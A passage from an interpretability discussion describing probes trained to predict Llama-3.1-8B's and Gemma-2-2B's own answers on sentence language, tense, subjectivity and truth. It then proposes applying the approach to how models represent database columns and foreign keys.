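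This probe is trained to predict the model's own answer, right or wrong, whereas most probes are trained on correct labels. Valer and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with questions about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity and truth. For tense and truth, the F1 between the probe's answers and the model's was about 0.9 or higher on both models. For language, it was 0.98 on Llama but 0.62 on Gemma.

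The subjectivity results show why the choice of labels matters. Llama's answers had an F1 of 0.63 against the correct labels, slightly below the score from always choosing the most common label. Yet the probe reproduced those answers with an F1 of 0.88. So a probe can succeed because the vectors predict what the model will answer, even if the model is often wrong. Gemma gave nearly the same probabilities for every sentence, so its answers are easy to predict even if the vectors contain nothing about subjectivity.

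These are properties of single sentences, not links between two items, so they don't show that a decoder-only model represents foreign keys. But they clarify what a column's vector can contain when the schema comes before the question. The vector for "country" can't reflect a later question about France, but it can contain general information about the column that a probe, or the model itself, combines with the question.

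The same approach could be useful for schemas. Researchers could ask a frozen model which column joins two tables, then train one probe to predict its answer and another to predict the declared foreign key. Both probes would use vectors from before the question. The informative cases would be the model's wrong answers. If the first probe predicted these on new databases, the vectors would contain information about the model's own choice of join, not just about the correct key.
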